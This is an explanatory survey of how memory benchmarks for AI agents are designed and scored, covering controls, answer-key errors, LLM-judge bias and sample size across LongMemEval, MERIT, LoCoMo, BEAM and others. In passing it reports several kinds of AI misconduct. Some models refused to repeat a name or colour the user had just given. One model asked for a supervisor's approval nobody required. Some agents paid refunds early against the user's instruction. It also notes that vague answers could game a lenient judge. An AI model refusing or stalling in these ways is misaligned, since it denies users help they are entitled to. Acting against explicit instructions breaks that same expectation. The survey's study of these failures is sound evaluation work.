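The usual mistake in the quotes test was to add the quote one reply too early or too late. An agent that does this has remembered the quote and the instruction but miscounted its own messages. GPT-4 Turbo failed all three quote tests in isolation and passed all three in the interleaved run at 2,000 tokens, whereas forgetting would produce the opposite pattern.

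Role-play caused other failures. In the restaurant scenario, Claude 3 Opus sometimes added stage directions about looking disappointed, and once it objected that it was an AI model and couldn't order food. Mixtral, an open model, wrote the waiter's lines as well as its own. Several commercial models refused to state the user's name or favourite colour, treating them as private even though the user had just supplied them.

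Failures at one stage of that scenario are hard to interpret. The waiter brings the wrong dish, and the agent should notice. GPT-4 Turbo noticed in all three isolated runs but failed every time at 2,000 tokens, even though its order was still well within its context window. Models that failed typically thanked the waiter enthusiastically. They may have lost track of the order, or they may have been agreeable out of habit.

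Models can perform worse simply because they receive information gradually. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that performance fell by 39% on average when an instruction was spread over several turns instead of given in one message. A further condition, which put all the pieces into one message, ruled out the possibility that the drop came from content lost in splitting the instruction. A model with this weakness could get a shopping list wrong after six updates even if it could repeat every update word for word.

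The opening announcement probably pushes scores the other way. It warns the agent that a memory test is coming, which ordinary users don't do, and this gives the agent a reason to write down every name, colour and grocery item. It also asks for very short replies, which discourages the agent from repeating the shopping list each time it changes. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues report no runs without the announcement, so the size of either effect is unknown.

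### Repetitions, marking and cost

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues acknowledge that three repetitions per scenario are few. The repetitions also weren't independent, because they took place in the same conversation and models tend to continue whatever pattern they have started. A model that began by listing the whole shopping list after each change usually kept doing so and passed every round, while one that began with a reluctant answer often became reluctant throughout. The published standard deviations come from repeatedly drawing one result per scenario and adding up the draws, so they show how much results varied within these conversations, but not how differently a new conversation might have gone.

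Marking also went wrong in several ways. GPT-4 Turbo accepted a reply about the wrong joke, and in the restaurant scenario it mistook questions about a dish for orders. The restaurant error is harder to repair because a wrongly failed agent never reaches the remaining stages. The researchers added points based on the same agent's other attempts, which involves some guesswork. They also corrected other errors by hand, and published both the automatic and corrected scores.

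More repetitions would have helped, but the experiments already cost about $7,200 and took 142 hours. They covered 15 agents in six settings, or at most $80 per run. The researchers spent the rest of their budget on second runs for selected agents, mainly those with high scores close to a competitor's.

### The benchmark and live testing since 2024

GoodAI published three releases between February and April 2024, and the paper uses version 3.5. Castillo and colleagues had planned conversations of millions of tokens, but GoodAI lists no later release among its posts on long-term memory. The posts after it announced the paper in October 2024 are about an experiment on step-by-step reasoning and the company's video game, *AI People*.

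Researchers still cite the benchmark, though they tend to run other tests. Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, mention it as earlier work on interleaved tasks, but their own experiment uses six-step shopping tasks in which later choices depend on earlier ones. The model sees one step at a time, and only the memory system can carry its previous answers forward. Across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average share of steps completed rose from 23.8% without memory to 31.6% with Mem0, but hardly any run completed all six. The distance between fact and question is short, and the difficulty comes from building on earlier decisions. An agent that rereads its history couldn't take part, because the program withholds the conversation.

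*Reconstructing the Right Episode* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different form of interleaving, in which a single thread mixes many topics without marking where one ends and another begins. The final message is an ordinary request, and the agent has to work out which earlier episode determines the right answer. This was difficult for both search-based systems and models with long context windows. A system that first divided the thread into episodes scored between 5.6 and 17.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative, depending on the model.

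*AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to GoodAI's live tester. A language model plays a user whose circumstances change over ten periods; the user might gain experience at work or take on a bigger team. Each session opens with a scripted remark that reveals some of these facts, and then the simulated user responds freely to the agent. At the end of each period, the agent answers multiple-choice questions whose correct answers depend on the user's current situation. Cheng and colleagues overlook GoodAI's tester when they write that all earlier memory benchmarks used pre-recorded conversations.

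To measure the effect of live conversation, they also tested ten memory setups, all using GPT-4.1 mini, once in live conversation and once on transcripts of conversations that another model had held. The setup that came first in live conversation, with a memory score of 0.291, came fourth on the transcripts, with 0.253. The ranking of plain language models changed much less. A likely reason is that a memory system stores what the agent itself said and asked, while a transcript contains another model's replies. Many of the gaps in score were only one or two hundredths of a point, so chance may have caused some of the reordering.

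Simulating the user with GPT-4.1 cost about $0.17 per simulated person, compared with about $13 for running GPT-4.1 as the agent under test.

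## How do test designers make sure that only memory can pass?

The shopping agent can send the June parcel to Station Road without remembering anything if the shop's delivery form already contains the new address. It can also remember the address and still fail if the answer key wrongly lists Mill Lane. Test designers guard against such cases through how they write the tasks and answer key, and by running controls, which repeat the test on the same agent and change only the information it receives.

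### Four controls

For the parcel test, the controls would work like this:

| Control | What the agent receives with the June order | What an unexpected score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No-memory | Nothing from the history | If high, the agent can pass by guessing, from general knowledge or through a leak |
| Random-passage | Randomly chosen parts of the history, as long as what its memory system would return | If high, almost any part of the history is enough |
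| Full-context | The entire history | If low, the agent can't pick out or use the evidence among everything else |
| Oracle | Only the sentence about moving to Station Road | If low, the trouble lies in reasoning, the question or the marking |

An agent's normal score minus its no-memory score measures how much the history helped. Its normal score minus its random-passage score measures how much choosing the right passages helped, because the model reads the same amount of text in both runs. The oracle score minus the normal score is roughly how much the agent lost because its memory system failed to store or find the evidence. If the full-context score is well below the oracle score, the extra text is distracting the model. These comparisons only work if every run uses the same model, instructions and marking, which *MemDelta* (2026) requires in its protocol for comparing memory systems.

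Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LazyMem*, ran something close to three of these controls on 40 questions, with the same reader model and judge throughout. The reader, Qwen3-32B, answered 10.0% of the questions correctly with no evidence and 77.5% with the messages that annotators had marked as necessary. When the researchers added the surrounding conversation, about 30,000 tokens in all, accuracy fell to 42.5%. Distraction therefore lowered this model's accuracy by 35 percentage points, and even without it the model missed more than a fifth of the questions.

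The gaps between scores are harder to interpret when other things change between runs. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a model answered 19 of 100 questions correctly from the question alone, 37 with a history of about 7,000 tokens, and 97 with selected evidence. The last run also used different instructions, and the researchers used the correct answers to select the evidence, which may have made the questions much easier than perfect retrieval would. The 60-point gap between the last two runs may therefore reflect more than the difficulty of finding the right passage.

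In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) used a control similar to random passages, giving the model only the most recent events. These averaged about 1,800 tokens, as much as the best memory system returned. The model scored 15.2% with no history, 73.0% with recent events and 96.8% with that memory system. Recent history therefore added about 58 points, and selecting and organising the history added another 24. The model might have scored lower with random passages, because recent messages are more likely to contain current facts. The full histories were also only a few thousand tokens long, so the recent events were a large part of them.

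A memory system can score higher than the oracle, which is a model given the messages marked as evidence. On 100 questions from LongMemEval, Yu and colleagues measured 82% for the oracle and 93% for the larger version of their own memory system. The annotators may have left out useful context, and the system also condenses messages into a form that may be easier to use.

The oracle control can still show where an improvement would help. *MemArena* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested small open models as personal assistants in a simulated community of 50 people. On reasoning questions, Qwen3-32B scored 45.5% with the best practical memory system and 70.0% with the oracle, so better retrieval could have helped it a lot. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 25.8% with the practical system and 25.1% with the oracle, so it couldn't make use of better evidence.

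Some designers use the oracle control as a filter when they write the test. *ConvoMem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) kept a question only if several models answered it reliably with all the relevant messages and couldn't answer it when some of those messages were missing. Fewer than 5% of the generated examples passed all the checks. The filter removes ambiguous questions, but probably also some fair ones that the checking models found too hard. If a benchmark has no such filter, a full-context run can show afterwards that the tasks are feasible. In *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), which tests agents on data about buildings, an agent answered 83.2% of the questions correctly when all the user's earlier messages were in its prompt.

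### Leaks through the task and its tools

An agent with tools has more ways to find an answer than one that only chats. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) describe MERIT, a benchmark in which agents handle customer support, computer operations and personal errands over four to six sessions. In one session, the user gives the agent a fact, such as the amount of an agreed partial refund, and tells it not to act yet. In a later session, the user asks for the refund without repeating the amount.

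When MERIT generates a task, a leak check makes sure that the value the agent needs doesn't appear in anything the agent will receive in the final session, or in the starting contents of the database that the agent's tools can read. The value must also be unique within the series. If two customers had both agreed to a refund of $30, an agent could get the right amount by remembering the wrong customer.

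In early runs, the leak check wasn't enough. Some agents paid the refund as soon as the customer mentioned it, despite the instruction to wait. The database then already contained the correct refund when the final session began, so the scoring program recorded a success even if the agent did nothing in that session. Mishra and Mishra now use delta scoring, which counts a success only if the required condition changes from false to true during the final session. In 9,940 scored sessions, 22 final tasks began with the condition already met, and all 22 count as failures.

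Change-only scoring can also fail agents that do remember. An agent that remembers paying the refund and rightly declines to pay it twice will fail. In the parcel test, so will an agent that updates the delivery form in April, as soon as the user mentions moving, and then relies on the form in June. Updating the form early is a sensible way to carry information forward, and under a functional definition it should count as memory. MERIT avoids most of this problem because its users forbid early action.

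A search for exact values can miss a clue that lets the agent work out the answer, so the no-memory control is a useful second check. In MERIT's pilot, agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions. The full-context control showed that an agent can also fail when it has the information it needs. Claude Opus 4.8 had every earlier session in its context but completed only 75% of one set of refund tasks, because it sometimes quoted the agreed amount and then asked for a supervisor's approval. A tester who saw only the final score could mistake this caution for forgetting.

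Writing style can also reveal which conversations contain the evidence. LongMemEval surrounds those conversations with filler from other datasets. Pakhomov and colleagues warn that a system could tell the two apart by style, though they don't show that any system has done so. They generated both the filler and the evidence for their own benchmark by the same method.

### Invented people and places

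A language model may have learned the answer to a question about a real person or place in training. Spencer cites a diagnostic test from another benchmark, MemGym, in which leading models answered 70 to 85% of questions from general knowledge when the names were real. An agent could therefore score 85% on such a test without remembering anything.

Inventing the people, companies and places removes this route. In Spencer's own collection, where everything is fictional, the model without any history scored between 15 and 17%. Much of that score probably came from abstention questions, where the correct answer is that the history doesn't say. An agent with no memory gets these right automatically, so testers should report them separately or pair each with a similar question that does have an answer, as Zhang and Ma do.

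The invented facts must also be hard to guess. An agent can sometimes guess a user's favourite colour by always answering "blue", but it won't guess an address such as 9 Station Road.

Changing real facts is riskier than inventing new ones. One question in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* is about the sport associated with a goaltender, and the expected answer is pesäpallo, a Finnish sport similar to baseball. The model answered "ice hockey". Test designers can't tell from this answer whether the model missed the statement in the history or found it but relied on general knowledge instead.

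### Where the answer key comes from

To build LoCoMo, Maharana, Lee and colleagues had language models write a personality and a timeline of up to 25 life events for each speaker (*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, 2024). Two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo then played the speakers, talking and sharing pictures over as many as 32 sessions. Human annotators edited nearly 15% of the messages and removed or replaced about 19% of the images. The result was ten conversations of about 16,000 tokens each. The questions came last, and the researchers took the answers from the finished conversations wherever they could.

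The timelines existed before the text, but the answer key for these questions depended on somebody reading the text correctly. According to Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), 99 of 1,540 answers, or 6.4%, are wrong in ways that affect scores, so an agent with perfect memory would score about 93.6%. One expected answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the speaker wrote only "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. The car's name appears only in the search phrase used to find the picture, and memory systems don't receive that phrase. In another case, a speaker mentions "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the key has Sunday's date. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

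Penfield Labs, which ran the audit, may gain if customers distrust its competitors' benchmark scores, because its own product gives AI assistants persistent memory (*Penfield Documentation*). But it published all 99 errors and its scripts, so anyone can check them. The best independent support comes from Yu and colleagues, whose three annotators found wrong answers in the key for 19 of 314 LoCoMo questions, or 6.1%. These included wrong dates and statements about the wrong person, the same kinds of error that Penfield found. Zep, which also sells a memory system, had separately complained of wrong speakers and of questions with several valid answers, such as a question about when someone went camping, though that person had camped in both July and August. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) repeats the 6.4% as "a reported estimate" but adds no new evidence.

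An error rate of about 6% in the answer key matters little when two systems are 30 points apart, because the errors penalise every accurate system, but it matters a good deal when the gap is two points, since a system can gain by giving the same wrong answer as the key. A question with a correct key can still test something other than memory. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* objects that many LoCoMo questions test reasoning, with expected answers such as "Middle-class or wealthy". An agent could recall every relevant remark and still draw a different conclusion.

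Errors in the answer key are easiest to find among the questions that every system fails. Fang and colleagues examined 97 such questions in their HaluMem experiments. In 34% of them, the expected answer couldn't be recovered from the evidence the benchmark cited, and in another 11%, the judge rejected an answer that contained the expected answer word for word. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because bad questions are concentrated in this group.

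### Fixing the facts first

Spencer reversed the order for a collection built in July 2026. A program first writes a fictional user's life as a list of dated facts. Each fact has a period when it is true, a label for how quickly such facts usually change, and a channel through which the agent learns it (a chat, or an email the user sent or received). For the shopping agent's user, the list would give Mill Lane as the home address until a date in April and Station Road from then on.

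A language model then writes the chats and emails from a list of the facts that each must contain. A checking step looks for every planted fact and requests a new version if one is missing. The program builds the questions directly from the original list, so nobody has to work out from the finished text what "last Saturday" meant. Finally, a model that can see the entire text tries to answer each question, and Spencer drops those it fails. Of 220 questions, 215 passed. The other five depended on facts that appeared only in emails from other people, such as a relative, and the model did not treat those facts as established.

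This method prevents misread conversations, but the language model can still add statements of its own. The checking step confirms that the planted facts are present but doesn't look for additions that might contradict them. Spencer found one case of invented content through the final check and acknowledges that it could have missed others. The generated users also state changes more clearly than real people, who half-mention moves and change their minds without saying so.

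Zhang and Ma similarly took most of their answers from the recorded state of their simulated community, but a language model wrote the answers to their factual questions.

### Errors by the judge

Even with a perfect answer key, a test needs a way to decide whether "the new place on Station Road" matches "9 Station Road". Simple text matching does this badly. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) points out that a scorer that looks for the expected phrase will pass a rambling answer that happens to contain it and fail a short, correct answer that uses different words. Most testers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that compares each answer with the key.

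Penfield Labs tested GPT-4o mini, the judge used in many LoCoMo evaluations, by generating a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for each of the 1,540 questions. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but often passed vague answers that contained none of the required details. The judge's instructions may be part of the reason. A LoCoMo judging prompt printed in *EnSIMem* (2026) instructs the judge to be generous and to accept a longer answer that "touches the same topic" as the correct one.

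Yu and colleagues found the opposite bias. They had a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grade 12 real setups' answers to LoCoMo questions. Three annotators checked all 3,768 verdicts and overturned 294, and in 293 of those the judge had rejected a correct answer. For example, it rejected "3" where the key had "3 weddings". The two findings are compatible because Penfield wrote its answers to fool the judge, while Yu and colleagues used answers that the systems produced. The 63% figure therefore shows that a system could raise its score with vague answers, but it doesn't show that published scores are inflated by anything like that amount.

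A judge that is stricter with some systems than with others can change their ranking. In the LoCoMo audit by Yu and colleagues, corrections added between 4 and 11 points, depending on the system. Ordinary search with 20 retrieved messages rose from 67% to 74%, overtaking a system called NanoMemory, which rose from 68% to 72%.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of answers gives some idea of its reliability. The judge in Zhang and Ma's study agreed with the majority of three annotators on 96.7% of right-or-wrong verdicts. In *A-TMA* (2026), a judge that could also award partial credit agreed with a human on only 72% of LoCoMo answers, and most disagreements were about where partial credit should begin. A cheaper check is to have a second model judge the same answers. Spencer had a model from a different family re-mark 8,985 answers, and the two judges agreed on 87.9%. Nearly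 all the disagreements were answers that only the first judge had accepted, so absolute scores were about 8 to 12 points lower under the second. A score of 90% under one judge and 80% under another may therefore reflect the same performance.

Testers can avoid much of this by choosing tasks that software can check, such as whether the parcel's address field contains the right street and number. The software has to allow for different formats. Mishra and Mishra used a program to detect whether agents had put remembered values into their tool calls. It disagreed with a human on 7 of 100 cases, and in all seven the human judged that the agent had used the value, typically in a format the program didn't check for.

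### How many questions are enough?

A score from a limited number of questions is an estimate. If the questions are independent, the usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is approximately:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on 20 questions is 1.96 × √(0.25/20), or about 22 percentage points either way. With 500 questions it is about 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. A large benchmark can still contain very small categories. LongMemEval has 500 questions, but Pakhomov and colleagues note that only 30 concern preferences and that some subgroups have as few as six. The margin is about 18 points for 30 questions and about 40 points for six.

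Comparing two setups on the same questions is more efficient than testing them on different ones, because only the questions where their results differ show which is better. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* reports 18 questions that were answered correctly only with the history and none that were answered correctly only without it. If the two conditions were equally good, all 18 differences would favor the same one about once in 131,000 tries. Chance almost certainly doesn't explain the gap, but the different instructions in the two runs might.

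The margin formula fails when many questions share one history. If the agent never stored the kettle conversation, it will get the user's current address, the date of the move and the fate of the kettle all wrong. Those three failures have one cause. A standard correction estimates how many independent questions the set is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of questions per history and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a history are correlated, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. LoCoMo's 1,540 audited questions come from ten conversations, an average of 154 each. If *ρ* were only 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, they would be equivalent to about 94 independent questions, and the margin of error would be 10 points instead of 2.5. At that *ρ*, adding questions about the same ten conversations could never raise the equivalent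 number of independent questions above 100, but adding new conversations could.

Running the same questions again helps even less. *When Does Overlap Help?* (2026) describes an analysis that first treated three runs as separate evidence, although the model's settings made them nearly identical. This overstated the result's statistical significance, and the researchers then averaged the runs for each question before testing. Repeated runs do measure how much an agent's answers vary by chance. Zhang and Ma did three runs and caution that their error bars cover only this variation, because every run used the same simulated community.

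Spencer therefore treats each user, rather than each question, as the independent unit. The longer histories cover six users, and one of the statistical tests checks whether the same system does better for all six. If the two systems were equally good, each user's result would be equally likely to favour either one, giving 64 equally likely patterns. Two of these favour the same system for every user, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.031, however many questions each user gets.

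## Which kinds of remembering do the tests cover?

The shopping agent could correctly give the user's current address but fail to say how many coffee orders the user placed this year or which of two complaints came first. Researchers therefore build batteries, collections of tests that score several abilities separately. Apart from updating, most of what they test falls under seven abilities.

The first three samples below and the last come from *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The samples about bank messages and novels come from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025), and the one about a quotation comes from GoodAI.

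| Ability | What the agent receives earlier | Test item | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a stated fact | The user mentions listening to audiobooks on the way to work, a 45-minute trip | How long is my commute? | 45 minutes each way |
| Combining facts across sessions | In separate chats, the user mentions a piano, an electric guitar, an acoustic guitar and a drum set | How many musical instruments do I own? | Four |
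| Ordering events in time | The user visits a museum with a friend on 22 January, another with their father in March, and a lecture at a third in April | On 25 June: how many months since my last museum visit with a friend? | Five |
| Remembering to act later | A quotation, to be added to the agent's third reply | An unrelated message | A normal reply plus the quotation |
| Learning a task from examples | Many messages from bank customers, each with one of 77 category labels | A new message | The right label |
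| Grasping a long narrative | A whole novel | Summarise it in 1,000 to 1,200 words | A summary close to the reference |
| Abstention | The user has a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon fish tank | How many fish are in my 30-gallon tank? | The user never mentioned a 30-gallon tank |

These abilities can fail separately. No single passage answers the question about instruments, and an agent whose search finds only three of the four will confidently answer "three". The user also says they are thinking of selling the drums, so the agent has to notice that the user still owns them. In the quotation test, nothing in the triggering message refers to the past. The new bank message may not closely resemble any of the earlier ones, so the agent has to work out what each label means.

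### Facts mentioned in passing: LongMemEval

LongMemEval has 500 questions on five abilities: information extraction, multi-session reasoning, temporal reasoning, knowledge updates and abstention. A language model proposed questions, and experts filtered and rewrote them all. The simulated user usually reveals the necessary facts indirectly. For example, the user asks for help with car insurance rather than announcing a new car.

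Each question has its own history of either about 50 sessions (115,000 tokens) or 500 sessions (1.5 million tokens). The agent receives the dated sessions one at a time and then the question. GPT-4o marks the answers, and its verdicts matched human experts' more than 97% of the time.

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when given only the sessions containing the evidence, and 60.6% when given the whole shorter history. Human testers also typed much shorter histories, of three to six sessions, into two commercial assistants and asked 97 of the questions. Running on GPT-4o, ChatGPT got 57.7% right and Coze got 33.0%. GPT-4o got 91.8% right when it read those sessions directly. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chat went on, while Coze often failed to record facts the user mentioned indirectly.

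### Learning and long narratives: MemoryAgentBench

Hu, Wang and McAuley's MemoryAgentBench has 2,071 questions and histories averaging between 103,000 and 1.44 million tokens, depending on the task. The test program cuts each history into pieces, usually of 512 or 4,096 tokens, and sends them to the agent in order. Every piece comes with an instruction to memorise it, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent notices what is worth keeping.

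Several questions share each history, which saves a lot of computation but makes their results less independent. For example, the 300 questions reused from LongMemEval share only five long dialogues.

The four competencies are accurate retrieval, test-time learning (the bank messages and film recommendations), long-range understanding (summaries of novels and questions about detective stories) and selective forgetting. Selective forgetting is a form of updating, and the FactConsolidation task tests it. The table shows the 2025 paper's average scores, out of 100, on the other three. GPT-4o-mini is a 2024 model.

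| System | Retrieval | Learning | Long-range understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the latest 128,000 tokens | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini with keyword search (BM25) | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini with HippoRAG-v2, which links facts in a graph | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, reading up to 400,000 tokens | 74.4 | 48.6 | 66.2 |

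Hu and colleagues conclude that search is better for retrieval and that long context windows are better for learning and long narratives. The second conclusion is convincing, because ten passages from a novel are a poor basis for summarising it, and no search-based system came close to plain GPT-4o-mini on the summaries.

The first half is weaker, because the paper states that most search-based agents beat GPT-4o-mini on retrieval, but in its averages only five of the 12 did. GPT-4o-mini was also at a disadvantage, because the retrieval histories averaged 197,000 to 534,000 tokens and much of the text had dropped out of its context window. The bank messages and similar labelling tasks took only 103,000 tokens, which fitted in the window. Part of the difference between abilities therefore comes from the length of the histories. GPT-4.1-mini, which can read a million tokens, scored 71.8 on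 retrieval, higher than any search-based system in the paper.

The learning score also combines tasks with very different results. GPT-4o-mini's 48.6 is the average of 82.0 for labelling messages and 15.1 for recommending films. The film score is the share of the correct films that appear among the model's first five suggestions.

### Ten abilities and up to ten million tokens: BEAM

LongMemEval fills its histories with unrelated chats. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, object that abrupt changes of topic make the relevant part easier to isolate. For each conversation in their benchmark, BEAM, a language model plans a storyline for one fictional user and then writes a continuous conversation from it. BEAM has 100 conversations, each between 100,000 and 10 million tokens long. Each comes with 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. A human evaluator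 checked the 2,000 questions.

BEAM tests all five of LongMemEval's abilities and adds summarising, following preferences, resolving contradictions, putting events in order and following standing instructions. Each question comes as the next message in the conversation. Annotators break each ideal answer into small requirements called nuggets, and an LLM judge scores the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each one.

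Event ordering needs a different score, because an agent can name every event and still get the sequence wrong. BEAM uses a version of Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of events. Without ties, it is:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

*n* is the number of events, *C* the number of pairs in the right order and *D* the number in the wrong order. Four events make six pairs. If the agent swaps two neighbouring events, five pairs are right and one is wrong, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The choice of scoring method affects comparisons between papers. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) reports that scoring event ordering with nuggets instead raised a system's overall BEAM score by about four points.

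The first results, from 2025, were poor. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, averaged 0.240 out of 1 on the shortest conversations and 0.104 on the longest, where it could read only the most recent part. Tavakoli and colleagues built a memory system called LIGHT that combines search, recent messages and running notes. It raised those averages to 0.358 and 0.266. No method scored above 0.053 on resolving contradictions at any conversation length.

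BEAM has only ten conversations at 10 million tokens, with 20 questions per ability, so the margin of error on a single ability can exceed 20 percentage points.

### What an agent learns from past work: LongMemEval-V2

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a memory system can gain experience with websites from records of other agents' work. This experience is like that of a new employee, who gradually learns where things are in the company's software and which buttons don't do what they seem to. Each record covers one attempt at a task on a website and includes every action the agent took, along with a screenshot and the text of every page it saw. The websites are a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum and ServiceNow, a system that companies use for internal requests. One task is to find an item that a colleague has requested and order the same thing.

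The 451 questions cover five abilities:

- **Static state recall** is remembering what pages contain and how they differ.
- **Dynamic state tracking** is knowing how an action changes a page.
- **Workflow knowledge** is knowing the steps of a common task.
- **Environment gotchas** are recurring problems on a particular site. In these questions, an inexperienced worker sends a screenshot and asks for help.
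- **Premise awareness** is noticing that a question assumes something false about the site, which is a form of abstention.

The smaller version has 100 records per history, or about 25 million tokens, and the larger has roughly 500, or about 115 million tokens. Around half of the attempts in each history failed, and many questions can be answered only from the failed ones.

The test uses an insert-and-query procedure:

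$$M_j = \text{Insert}(M_{j-1},\ h_j), \qquad c = \text{Query}(M_n,\ q), \qquad \hat{y} = A(q,\ \text{Trunc}(c))$$

The program sends the memory system one record *h* at a time, and the system can change its memory *M* in any way. After the last of the *n* records, the program sends the question *q* and gets back text and images, *c*. It trims *c* to 200,000 tokens and passes it to a fixed reader model *A*, Qwen3.5-9B, which writes the answer *ŷ*. Software marks the structured answers, and an LLM judge marks the rest. Like MemFail's interface, this one suits systems that return text and has no obvious place for memory held in a model's weights.

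Without any history, the best of seven leading models answered 14.1% of the questions correctly. That run left out the questions with false premises. In the main experiment, the results were as follows:

| Method | 25 million tokens | 115 million tokens | Average | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reader with no history | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Strongest RAG baseline | 51.0% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 0.2–0.3 |
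| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 57.8% | 26–27 |
| Codex | 69.9% | 68.7% | 69.3% | 177–186 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 72.5% | 108–140 |

The RAG baseline searches extracts from the records and a model's notes on each one. AgentRunbook-R, which the researchers designed, also stores descriptions of how each action changed the page, and uses a model to write its search queries. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs here on GPT-5.4-mini and searches the records as files, with no special memory software. AgentRunbook-C is the researchers' version of Codex, with added instructions, summaries of the available records and a script for inspecting them.

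An ordinary programming agent beat the strongest RAG baseline by about 21 percentage points, but took around three minutes per question instead of a fraction of a second. The additions in AgentRunbook-C mainly saved time. On the larger histories, AgentRunbook-C led plain Codex by only 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The times exclude insertion, when AgentRunbook-R has a model describe every change of page.

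Oracle controls show that finding the right record is only part of the difficulty. When Qwen3.5-9B was given the complete records that contained the answer, it got only 59.6% of the questions right. It got 82.5% when the researchers cut the records down to the relevant pages and added notes. Codex got 89.7% by inspecting the right records as files and answering directly. It got only 51.7% of the gotchas that way, however, so a low score in that category may have little to do with memory. The category also has only 29 questions, judging by the published percentages.

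### One task record at a time: AMA-Bench

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses agents' records, but each question concerns a single record. The records average 57,000 tokens and cover web browsing, programming, database queries, games, simulated household robots and open-ended research with tools. Graduate-level annotators wrote 12 questions for each record, 2,496 in total. The questions test recall of what happened when, causal inference (such as what had to be true before an action could work), state updating, and state abstraction (picking out the key information from repetitive logs).

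GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, scored 72.3% when it read the records directly. It did best on causal inference, at 80.5%, and worst on state abstraction, at 60.4%. The smaller Qwen3-32B scored 51.8% by reading the records directly, 46.1% with the best existing memory system, and 21.0% with Mem0. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these systems suit chat, which contains a lot of padding, better than logs, where almost any line may matter. Their system, AMA-Agent, raised Qwen3-32B's score to 57.2% by recording which events caused which and searching by keyword when similarity search wasn't enough.

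Across six memory setups, scores on questions about a record correlated strongly with success at actual tasks. The correlation was 0.96 in a text adventure game and 0.98 in database work, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But six setups is a small sample, and even with a strong correlation, a large gain in question answering can come with a much smaller gain in task success. In the database work, HippoRAG answered 50.5% of the questions and Mem0 answered 12.9%, but HippoRAG completed only 23.8% of the tasks, compared with 15.6% for Mem0.

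### When forgetting looks like abstention

An agent that has no memory and always declines to answer would score 6% on LongMemEval, where 30 of the 500 questions test abstention, and 10% on BEAM.

Something similar happened in BEAM's longest conversations. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could read only the latest part, scored 0.75 on abstention and no more than 0.22 on anything else. Llama 4 Maverick had also lost most of the conversation but scored 0.05 on abstention, because it rarely declined to answer. When it was given five retrieved passages instead of the long text, its abstention score rose to 0.70. These abstention scores reflect how readily a model declines at least as much as what it remembers.

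*Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026) reports another case, from MemLens, a test of memory for text and images. MemAgent-7B had the highest overall score of seven published memory agents but scored only 13.64 on refusing unanswerable questions. Mem0 scored 77.27 on refusal and did much worse on the other types of question.

The judge in LongMemEval-V2 gives no credit for a bare "unknown", so the agent has to identify what is wrong with the question. It can still get credit without doing so by saying that it can't check because it has no access to the user's particular system. Evidence that looks relevant can also mislead. AgentRunbook-R did not improve on the RAG baseline for these questions, since it passed the reader such evidence without pointing out the false premise. AgentRunbook-C had instructions to look for such contradictions and did better.

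### Where the lists agree

"Partly" in this table means that a battery tests something close to the ability or only a simple form of it.

| Ability | LongMemEval | MemoryAgentBench | BEAM | LongMemEval-V2 | AMA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a stated fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combining facts across sessions | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Ordering events in time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
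| Updating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Remembering to act later | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Learning a task from examples | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Grasping a long narrative | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Abstention | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

All five benchmarks test recall, and most test time and change, but they agree less than these labels suggest. MemoryAgentBench classifies its 300 LongMemEval questions as accurate retrieval, while LongMemEval divides its questions among five abilities. Hu, Wang and McAuley argue that most of these questions mainly require finding the right passages. If they are right, several of LongMemEval's abilities are the same ability at different levels of difficulty.

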